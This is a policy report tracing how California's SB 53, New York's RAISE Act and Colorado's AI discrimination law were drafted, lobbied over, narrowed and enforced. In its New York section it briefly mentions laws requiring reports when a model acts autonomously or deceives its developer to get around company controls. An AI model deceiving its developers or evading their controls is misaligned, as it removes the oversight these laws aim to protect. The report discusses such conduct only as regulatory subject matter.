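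When the company releases the model, it must publish a transparency report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can include this information in a system card or model card, which many developers already publish. It may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must describe what it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

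The company also has duties that are not tied to a model's release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must report a *critical safety incident* to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

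The company may not retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. This protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, although other staff keep their existing right to report illegal conduct. Protected employees can sue, and if one shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

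For everything else, only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to it. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to about $10 million for a first violation involving even the least expensive covered model. The attorney general can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, which makes previously voluntary promises enforceable. But the law sets no minimum standard for those promises, so a company can limit its liability by promising less.

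### What left the bill over the summer

Wiener narrowed the bill substantially on September 5. The table compares the main changes listed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis with what industry groups had publicly requested at the July hearing.

| Provision | Earlier version | Enacted text | Request at the July hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | The California Chamber of Commerce objected to audits, and CCIA endorsed its comments |
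| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | The Chamber wanted enforcement only for material violations, with a chance to fix mistakes |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million | None; the Chamber and TechNet opposed using company size as a measure of risk |
| Models covered by the disclosure duties | All of a large developer's general-purpose models, with some exclusions | Only those above 10^26 operations | TechNet |
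| Power to change the thresholds | Attorney general | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | None |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published online | Confidential summaries to the state | The Chamber and TechNet wanted less detailed disclosure |
| Stolen model weights | Any theft reportable | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured | The Chamber wanted a narrower definition |
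| Cyberattacks | Model conducts or assists in one | Model acts without meaningful human oversight | The Chamber wanted a narrower definition |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected | None |

Daylami told the July hearing that the Chamber was "heavily concerned" about the audits. She argued that nobody understands the technology better than its developers, and that a "cottage industry" of auditors would not make it safer. She said some members had raised concerns about the recent amendments but did not name those members, so it is unclear from the record whether any frontier lab asked for the audit requirement to be removed. Her argument about expertise did not really fit the proposal, because an auditor could check whether a company had run the tests it promised without understanding the model better than the company does. The shortage of qualified auditors was a better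 objection, although the 2030 start date partly answered it. Illinois adopted the first audit requirement in 2026.

Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the September hearing that the final changes came from negotiations with Newsom's administration as well as with stakeholders (CalMatters). Because Newsom could veto the bill, his staff probably had more influence over the result than any of the associations. No public record shows whether the administration or the associations insisted on dropping audits.

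The narrower definitions also matter, though they attracted less attention than the audits. A company would not have to report a foreign intelligence service's theft of its model weights if nobody was hurt. Hackers could also use a model to help plan and carry out an attack on a power grid without creating a "catastrophic risk" as the law defines it, because people would be directing the attack. Wiener had named attacks on the electric grid among the harms that concerned him.

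In a joint letter on the September text, the Chamber, CCIA and TechNet thanked Wiener for his amendments but still opposed the bill unless he changed it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to fix violations. The July amendments had included a 30-day grace period for the least serious violations, but Wiener dropped it when he replaced the tiered penalties with a single maximum. The associations also objected that SB 53 rewrote whistleblower law for one industry, though the Chamber had taken no position when the bill consisted mostly of whistleblower protections.

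Their strongest point was that a revenue threshold misses small companies that can build powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek. They quoted the working group's warning that general thresholds based on a developer's size seemed "generally undesirable". The working group also worried that such thresholds would catch large firms in other industries that were only trying out AI. SB 53 avoids this by also requiring 10^26 operations, but it still misses small developers with powerful models, and raising the revenue threshold to $500 million exempted more of them. The committee had chosen $100 million to spare startups, borrowing the figure from a transparency proposal by Anthropic, and nobody publicly explained the increase.

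### OpenAI's letter of August 11

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom during these negotiations. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, proposed that California treat developers as already compliant with the state's requirements if they signed a parallel framework or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. One such framework was the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary code for meeting EU rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the European code, and it had already committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on tests of national-security risks.

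The proposal would have made OpenAI compliant in California from the first day, because signing would have been enough whether or not the company then kept its commitments. OpenAI would still have had obligations in Europe, but California's attorney general could not have penalized it for breaking its own safety framework.

Accounts differ on whether Lehane's letter opposed SB 53. He did not name the bill, criticize any of its clauses or ask for a veto, so the letter did not literally oppose it. But he asked for an exemption that would have removed most of the bill's force for the companies it targeted. He also warned against a "liability regime", which SB 53 did not create, and against an AI version of the state's environmental review law. The legislature's closest label for this position would be "oppose unless amended".

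In 2024, OpenAI had wanted California to leave catastrophic risks to the federal government, but in the 2025 letter it accepted that the state might have its own rules and asked that compliance elsewhere count as meeting them.

Wiener's final text adopted a small part of this idea. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance on incident reporting that is roughly as strict as California's rules, or stricter, and developers may then follow it instead. The clause doesn't cover the European code or the duty to publish a framework, and a developer that chooses the federal standards but fails to meet them violates California law. TechNet had also suggested national coordination of incident reports, so the clause can't be credited to OpenAI alone.

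### Endorsement, opposition and remarks after signing

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after Wiener narrowed it. The company still preferred a federal law but wrote that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It argued that without a legal requirement, competition could push labs to cut back their safety disclosures. It also said that the computation threshold might miss some powerful models, that developers should have to disclose more about their tests, and that regulators should be able to update the rules. It did not ask for the audits to be restored. The September amendments had just reduced the required detail and removed the attorney general's power to update the rules.

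The Consumer Technology Association, BSA and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. In a letter reprinted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and said developers would have to plan for "every conceivable misuse scenario". Its objection to a $100 million threshold for computing costs was out of date, since the September text did not contain that threshold. In July, the Consumer Technology Association's lobbyist had said, "We love CalCompute but remain opposed to the rest of the bill."

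At the September hearing, Dixon asked why the large platforms had taken no position. Wiener replied that he couldn't speak for them. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

Companies that had stayed silent responded politely after Newsom signed the bill. Nolan (2025), in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, reported that Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called the law "a positive step" toward balanced regulation. OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", apparently a reference to the clause on incident reports. The companies gave up nothing by making these statements, so the statements are poor evidence of what they had wanted in August.

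Andreessen Horowitz remained critical. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, said the law risked "squeezing out startups" and would encourage 50 different state regimes. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another sponsor of the bill, called the concern about startups "overblown" because the law would cover only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Woodside was right about the text of SB 53. McCune's warning about other states was more plausible, since Newsom presented the law as a model. The effect of similar laws on startups would depend on whether other states copied California's thresholds.

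### Did the law only codify what labs already did?

Supporters often argued that SB 53 required little that was new. Anthropic said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches. The bill's sponsors called its requirements minimal compared with companies' voluntary practices. Legislators partly agreed. They wrote in the act that major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks a best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

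| Duty | Practice before the law | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Leading labs published one voluntarily | Penalties for breaking it, and reasons for changing it |
| Report on each new model | Common, but uneven in timing and content | Required by the day of release |
| Risk assessments of internal use | No major developer published them | Confidential summaries to the state |
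| Incident reports | No general duty to tell the state | Deadlines of 15 days or 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Covered mainly reports of illegal conduct | Covers serious dangers that break no law, for safety staff |

The argument is strongest for the first two duties and weakest for internal use. Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote in July that publishing assessments of internal use was something "no major developer currently does". The September amendments made this duty much easier by keeping the summaries confidential, but it remained new. The first two duties also mean that a company can no longer quietly abandon a promise it made in its framework.

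Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that the company published its plan on December 19, less than two weeks before the law took effect. The plan covers how Anthropic evaluates and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of an AI system, and how it would respond to a safety incident. Much of this was already familiar to Anthropic, which had a published safety policy. That supports its claim about its own practices, but it is weak evidence about the industry, because the company that found the law easiest to endorse was also likely to find it easiest to follow.

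Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called the law "a step forward" but wanted stronger minimum standards and rigorous outside evaluations. Without them, the law's effect depends heavily on what each company chooses to put in its framework. A company can still weaken its safeguards if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

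## New York's RAISE Act, 2025 to 2026

Under SB 53, a California developer may release a model that fails the developer's own safety tests unless its published framework prohibits the release. New York legislators passed a stricter rule on June 12, 2025, before SB 53 contained any disclosure duties. Their Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act barred large developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the condition that the legislature replace most of it with text modeled on SB 53.

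### From the March draft to the June vote

Assemblymember Alex Bores, a former Palantir employee with a master's degree in machine learning, sponsored the bill with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Bores said AI companies had not honored the spirit of safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he gave the affected companies a draft in 2024 and a second that December. Some responded in detail, but he said venture capital groups in California chose not to propose edits and later spent money to defeat the bill.

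The version that the New York State Senate printed in March 2025 required a yearly independent audit and protected employees who reported dangers. It capped fines at 5% of a developer's computing costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones. It also voided contract terms that passed a developer's liability on to its customers.

On May 12, eight organizations, including BSA, CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, asked legislative leaders to reject the bill. In their letter, R Street's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), they called the audits a barrier to new developers and said the fines would penalize "the very resources that drive AI research and development." They also warned that the bill would harm New York's 2,000 AI startups, although its duties applied only to companies spending, or planning to spend, more than $100 million on computing.

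Before the vote, the sponsors removed the audits, the whistleblower section and the rule on contract terms. They also replaced maximum fines set as a percentage of a developer's computing spending with fixed maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The new maximums were lower only for developers that had spent more than $200 million on computing, so the largest labs gained the most.

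### What the legislature passed

The June text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to any *large developer*, meaning a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. Only final training runs counted toward the total. The bill had no revenue threshold, so it could have covered a company like Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's startup, which Transformer described as probably doing large training runs without revenue.

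The bill also covered some smaller models made by *knowledge distillation*, in which a developer uses a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Such a model counted as a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million. Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that this provision was meant to cover companies like China's DeepSeek. The text may not have achieved that, because a company that spent $6 million distilling one model would have trained a frontier model but would not have been a large developer until its total spending passed $100 million.

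Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to publish a safety protocol, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not deploy the model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." *Critical harm* meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. Deployment included a company's own use of the model, except for training and testing, so the ban could have covered a model never released to the public.

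SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, contained nearly the same ban. In July 2025, Phillips-Robins and Singer compared the three main frontier bills, from California, New York and Michigan, of which only New York's restricted releases.

Large developers had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had occurred. The theft of a model's weights or a critical failure of its controls counted as a safety incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. Reports went to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The attorney general could seek fines and court orders, but individuals could not sue.

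### The campaign against the bill

On June 17, two associations asked Hochul to veto the bill. CCIA (2025) said it would remove legal protections that developers use to manage misuse by others, and that this would especially harm openly shared models. That complaint fits the March rule on contract terms, which the sponsors had already deleted.

Hedger (2025) wrote for NetChoice in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* that the bill would add to a patchwork of state laws and that terms like "unreasonable risk" were too vague for a general-purpose technology. He also argued that making companies describe how they would reduce harm was compelled speech under the First Amendment, citing a 2024 appeals court ruling in NetChoice's case against California. The speech argument applies equally to SB 53 and to the final version of the RAISE Act.

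Hedger compared AI developers to a car manufacturer, which is not liable when a driver speeds. Gounardes (2025) had used cars to make the opposite point, asking whether parents would let a child ride without a seatbelt or airbags. Both are right about cars, since the law punishes the speeding driver and also requires the manufacturer to fit seatbelts. The bill worked in a similar way. If another person used a model to cause harm, the harm counted against the developer only if three conditions held:

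- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm
- the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities
- better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm

Developers therefore did not have to predict every misuse, contrary to Hedger's claim. His complaint about vagueness was stronger. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society, who did not share NetChoice's position, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", an issue with many laws.

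The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, ran the most visible campaign. Transformer found that the group signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York in 2025. One contract covered recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" through petitions and social media. The group also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising about New York bills. Almost $60,000 of that went to Google ads against the RAISE Act, which Google showed more than six million times. Some of the group's Facebook ads gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor.

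*New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reports that the AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and academic institutions, spent a further $17,000 to $25,000 on advertising in about a month. The bill's sponsors later claimed that opponents had spent millions. The published figures for the two campaign groups total somewhat over $350,000, excluding Alphabet's and Meta's lobbying on this and similar bills.

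The bill's supporters included labor groups, some startups and investors, and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Transformer cited polling in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill. In a December 12 letter published by Tech Oversight (2025), New York parents urged Hochul to sign the bill as passed. Some of the parents blamed chatbots or social media for the deaths of their children.

### Anthropic's criticism and Bores's reply

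Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, criticized the bill's drafting in a public thread soon after it passed. He said some key definitions were unclear and a company with a deficient safety plan might get no chance to correct it before the state took action. He thought the 72-hour reporting deadline was too short for such a broad category of incidents and would lead companies to report trivial problems. He also warned that multimillion-dollar fines for "minor, technical violations" threatened smaller companies. Anthropic ideally wanted a single national rule, and wanted state bills to focus narrowly on transparency.

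Bores called parts of the thread misleading. He replied that the bill covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computing for final training runs, and that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations. Financial firms already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and the bill required only a short initial report. He thought giving companies a right to fix violations first would leave the attorney general's enforcement "effectively toothless".

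Bores was right about smaller companies, and the bill also directed courts to base fines on the severity of the violation. Clark had a stronger case about incidents. One category of incident was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", which AI agents do routinely. Only the requirement of demonstrable evidence of increased risk kept an agent's harmless mistakes from being reportable, and companies would have had to decide within three days whether an incident met that requirement.

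Anthropic had made the same objection to the deadline in SB 1047, and SB 53 later set the 15-day limit Anthropic preferred. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reported that Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July, the month after Clark's thread.

### Hochul's rewrite

According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, New York legislators traditionally hold a passed bill until the governor asks for it, and the governor can wait until the end of the year if the bill is controversial. SB 53 became law while the RAISE Act was waiting. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies and startups were urging Hochul to bring the RAISE Act closer to SB 53.

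In the second week of December, Hochul sent legislators a version of the bill that replaced the entire text with SB 53's language, almost word for word. Her version set a 15-day reporting deadline and capped fines at $1 million. People who had seen it told Lapowsky that it went further than Tech:NYC, the city's technology association, had requested, because Tech:NYC preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. One of them saw little difference between signing this version and vetoing the bill, since the large developers already had to follow the same rules in California. Hochul reportedly threatened a veto if the sponsors refused her version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

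That same week, a political committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began running ads against Bores, who was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed that the committee had "scared" Hochul. Her spokesperson said donations did not affect her decisions. Bores himself had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for her campaign.

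The sponsors won back several provisions before Hochul signed the bill on December 19. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she wrote that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." Legislators introduced the agreed replacement in January 2026, and she signed it on March 27, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

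The June text was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, around March 19. Because of the delay, New York's release ban seems to have been in force for about a week, although the attorney general had little reason to enforce a law that everyone had agreed to replace.

### The two versions compared

The table compares the June 2025 text with the replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

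| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Enacted in March 2026 | Compared with SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | Ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | Same |
| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Same |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million | No separate rule | Same |
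| Size of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same |
| Safety plan | Must describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk | Must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" ten subjects | Slightly stricter |
| Stolen model weights | Reportable if the theft shows increased risk | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured | Same |
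| Reporting deadline | 72 hours, including for reasonably suspected incidents | 72 hours, including for reasonably suspected incidents | Stricter; California allows 15 days |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Stricter for repeat violations |
| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general brings lawsuits | Stricter; the office can write rules |
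| Registration | None | Ownership statement every two years and a share of the office's costs | Stricter |
| Whistleblowers | No protection | No protection | Weaker |
| Effective date | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 | A year later |

Removing the release ban made the biggest difference. For example, a company's tests might show that its new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, and that users can easily get around its safeguards. Under the June text, the attorney general could have asked a court to block the release and sought up to $10 million. Under the replacement, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessment, but it can release the model unless its own framework promises to hold back such models. If the company breaks that promise, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million.

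The replacement also has two of SB 53's gaps. Its main duties don't apply to well-funded labs with little revenue, and the clause on fines for missed incident reports mentions only large developers.

Lapowsky reported that Hochul's first proposal required companies to report incidents only after harm had occurred. The enacted definition makes one exception, for a model that deceives its developer to get around the company's controls. The company must report this behavior if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

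The new office is the sponsors' most important gain. It can issue regulations to carry out the law and consider additional reporting requirements, such as having companies send it their frameworks or information after an incident. California's emergency services office has no comparable general power. New York's office must publish a yearly report from 2028, and the public can report incidents to it. Large developers pay for it, and those that fail to register face fines of $1,000 a day. Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country" in City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). That is fair about state oversight of frontier developers at the time, but California offered stronger protection to employees who report dangers.

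### Does the law require an audit?

Published accounts have differed on whether the RAISE Act requires companies to hire outside auditors. DWT told clients in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) that the act requires a yearly independent audit with a published report. MultiState wrote that the final law contains no such requirement. By July 2026, DWT agreed, writing in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that neither California nor New York requires audits.

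The statute supports MultiState's account. Subdivision 4 of section 1421 was the audit clause in the March 2025 bill, but in the June text it is the 72-hour reporting rule, and the word "audit" appears nowhere in the new duties. DWT's first description closely follows the deleted clause, so the firm seems to have used an earlier version of the bill.

The enacted law mentions outside evaluators twice. A large developer's framework must describe how the company handles "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on each new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could meet the reporting requirement by stating that no outsiders were involved. A regulator might argue that the framework requirement assumes some outside assessment, but the law sets no minimum and does not say who qualifies as an evaluator. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful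 Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reasonably concludes that companies have almost complete discretion. But a company that promises outside assessments in its framework can be fined for skipping them.

The new office probably cannot fill this gap, because it can add only reporting and publication requirements to the existing duties, not a requirement to hire an auditor.

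### An industry win or a drafting convenience?

OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signing, telling The New York Times that similar laws in two large states were good for policy overall (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). OpenAI's Chris Lehane still preferred a federal standard but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction." Tech:NYC (2025) said that aligning the two laws would reduce the patchwork of state rules and give companies clearer expectations.

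Because the rules match, a developer can write one framework for both states, and regulators can compare its reports using the same definitions. Hochul's office presented the law as a "unified benchmark" while Congress failed to act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The replacement partly answered Hochul's complaint about specificity, since it lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, while the June text relied heavily on words like "reasonable" and "appropriate".

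The most important changes all favored developers, and convenience does not explain them. New York could have copied California's definitions and kept the release ban as an additional section, just as it kept the 72-hour deadline. The $100 million computing threshold was already specific, and lower fines would not have simplified paperwork. Lobbyists had argued for uniformity with a California text that other companies and associations had already helped to narrow.

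The alignment with California was therefore convenient for the industry and a substantial, though incomplete, win. NetChoice and CCIA had asked for a veto and did not get it. Large developers already had to publish frameworks in California, so much of New York's text added little to their work. The provisions that added more were the ones the sponsors had saved, including one for a regulator that can demand more information without waiting for the legislature.

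## Colorado's law is delayed, challenged and replaced, 2025 to 2026

Colorado replaced SB 24-205, its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, with a weaker text before enforcing it, as New York did with its RAISE Act. Legislators failed to amend the law in spring 2025, postponed it that August, and repealed it in May 2026, seven weeks before it was due to take effect.

Governor Jared Polis objected to Colorado's 2024 AI law partly because it held companies responsible for unintentional discrimination, according to Governing. In June 2024 he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the law's sponsors jointly called for changes. A task force of legislators, companies and consumer advocates then spent about a year looking for a compromise.

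### The failed amendment of spring 2025

Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the law, introduced SB 25-318 to amend it nine days before the 2025 session ended. The bill would have removed the duty of reasonable care, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025). The Colorado Sun reported that it would also have delayed the costliest duties until 2027 and raised the exemption for small companies from those with fewer than 50 workers to those with fewer than 100.

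The Colorado Technology Association opposed it anyway. Its president, Brittany Morris Saunders, told the Senate business committee on May 5 that Colorado was still the only state with such a law, and asked for a delay to the end of 2026. Seth Sternberg, chief executive of the technology firm Honor and a member of the task force, called the bill a "poorly executed patch". The Colorado Bankers Association objected that the bill's exemption for anti-fraud software did not apply to consequential decisions, which now included the denial of a good or service. Banks feared having to notify customers whenever their systems blocked a suspicious card payment.

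Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, said the sponsors had given industry 90% of what it wanted, and that technology firms could not agree among themselves on the rest. She wanted workers to know when and how companies were using AI on them. Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, called the bill "inadequate" to fix the 2024 law and recommended a delay if legislators could not do better. Amazon registered its position on the bill as "amending", according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025).

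At Rodriguez's request, the committee voted five to two to shelve his bill. That day Polis, Weiser, Senator Michael Bennet and other Democrats urged legislators to postpone the law until January 2027. In the House, Representative William Lindstedt tried to pass a delay, but Titone kept talking until midnight and the bill died, according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations*. Titone complained that AI companies had panicked only after Rodriguez withdrew his bill.

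The state's main technology association turned down a bill that would have ended the duty of care. It had only a week to study the text, and Saunders said her board would have sought amendments if it had thought the bill was an improvement. But the association was also gambling that it could get a delay and then a better bill, and it eventually got both.

### The special session of August 2025

Polis called legislators back in August 2025, mainly to fill a budget gap, and added the AI law to the agenda. Simon, in *Colorado’s AI Act*, counted four rival bills. Two would have repealed most or all of the law, and one would have limited it to employment and public safety. Rodriguez's bill, SB 25B-4, would have rewritten it around disclosure. Industry lobbyists favored HB 25B-1008, which would have left only minimal disclosure duties, while consumer groups backed Rodriguez (Oduro, 2025, *In Delaying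 Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power*). Simon cites an Axios Denver count of about 150 lobbyists working on Rodriguez's bill alone, for more than 100 companies and organizations.

One dispute was about how much a company should disclose. Rodriguez's first draft would have required a company that refused someone a job or loan to list the twenty personal characteristics that most influenced the decision. He dropped that requirement during the weekend's negotiations.

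The harder dispute was about *joint and several liability*, under which a person harmed by two firms can collect the whole sum from either. If a court awarded a rejected job applicant $100,000 for discrimination and found the software vendor 70% at fault and the employer 30%, she could collect all $100,000 from the vendor, which would then have to recover $30,000 from the employer. Rodriguez's bill applied this rule to developers and deployers, with some protections for firms that met certain conditions. According to Simon, Rodriguez removed those protections during the Senate debate, then offered to withdraw the liability provision when the deal began to fail.

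Democratic leaders thought they had an agreement on Sunday, August 24, but it had collapsed by Monday morning. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) quoted Rodriguez saying that business, consumer advocates, labor and educators had come together, but "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability." BSA said only that the deal "fell short" and that Colorado could now write "clearer, more practical rules", according to Alamosa Citizen's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state’s AI law*.

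Rodriguez's account comes from an angry sponsor, but it fits the companies' interests. The 2024 law put most of the work on deployers, such as employers, lenders and hospitals. Shared liability would have shifted some of their liability to vendors. The business coalition against the law therefore divided once legislators turned from how much to regulate to who would pay for a discriminatory decision.

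Rodriguez replaced his thirteen-page bill with one that only moved the law's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Titone removed her name from the bill in protest. The Senate passed the delay 29 to 3 and the House 48 to 14, and Polis signed it on August 28. Simon argued that the delay was not a victory for the industry, because every duty in the law survived and the law's supporters had already offered a three-month delay. His prediction that the politics had turned against the industry proved wrong in the next session.

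### xAI's lawsuit and the freeze on enforcement

A working group that Polis convened drafted a replacement. Before legislators voted on it, xAI sued Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026, asking for an injunction against SB 24-205. Elon Musk had backed California's bill on catastrophic risks in 2024, but his company regarded a law on discrimination as an attempt to control what its models say. The complaint made several constitutional claims:

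- **Free speech.** xAI treated a model's output as expression, and said the law forced developers to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). It also objected to having to publish how it reduces bias.
- **Equal protection.** The law's definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted uses meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, xAI called this a double standard based on race.
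- **Interstate commerce.** The Constitution limits a state's power to regulate business outside its borders. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* notes that xAI has its headquarters in Palo Alto and no Colorado offices.
- **Due process.** xAI said terms such as "high-risk" and "historical discrimination" were too vague for a company to know what the law required.

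The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. In its complaint, quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), the department argued that a company afraid of liability would adjust its system until racial and other disparities disappeared, even if no court had found them unlawful. On this view, the law would lead companies to discriminate.

The equal protection claim had a clear target in the exemption for diversity programs. The free speech claim fit xAI less well, because SB 24-205 applied only to consequential decisions and would not have covered most of what Grok, xAI's chatbot, tells its users. The objection to compulsory disclosures could apply well beyond Colorado, because nearly every state AI law requires some.

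No judge has ruled on any of this. On April 24, Weiser agreed to pause enforcement, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the pause on April 27. His order bars Weiser from investigating or starting any other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any replacement for SB 24-205 passed in the same session, and its wording does not limit the protection to xAI.

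Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gave xAI's deadline for that request as June 11. The order sets it at 28 days after the state adopts its final rules, a phrase the firm's quotation omits. If Weiser adopts the rules on the last permitted day, January 1, 2027, xAI has until January 29. It had not filed the request by mid-November 2026, so the replacement law will probably take effect with its enforcement frozen.

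### What SB 26-189 changed

The replacement drew support from both sides of the earlier dispute. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) records that both the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association testified in favor on May 5. The state's teachers' union, hospital association and disability coalition also supported the bill. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports, a communications workers' local, and the investor-backed American Innovators Network all wanted amendments. The summary doesn't list their proposed changes, which probably differed given how different the groups were. No witness opposed the bill outright, and the committee passed it 5 to 0. Polis signed it on May 14.

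The table compares SB 24-205 with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Subject | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Tools that process personal data and "materially influence" a consequential decision |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, for developers and deployers | None; existing discrimination laws still apply |
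| Testing by deployers | Risk-management program, yearly impact assessment, yearly check for discrimination | None |
| Developer's duty to report probable discrimination | To the attorney general and customers within 90 days | None |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Intended uses, training data and limits | Similar, plus notice of material updates |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
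| Explanation of an adverse outcome | Main reasons, the system's contribution and the kinds of data | Plain description of the decision and the tool's role within 30 days; more about the tool and data on request |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not of opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | If technically feasible | As far as commercially reasonable |
| Small firms | Fewer than 50 workers: exempt from the program and assessment, on conditions | No exemption |
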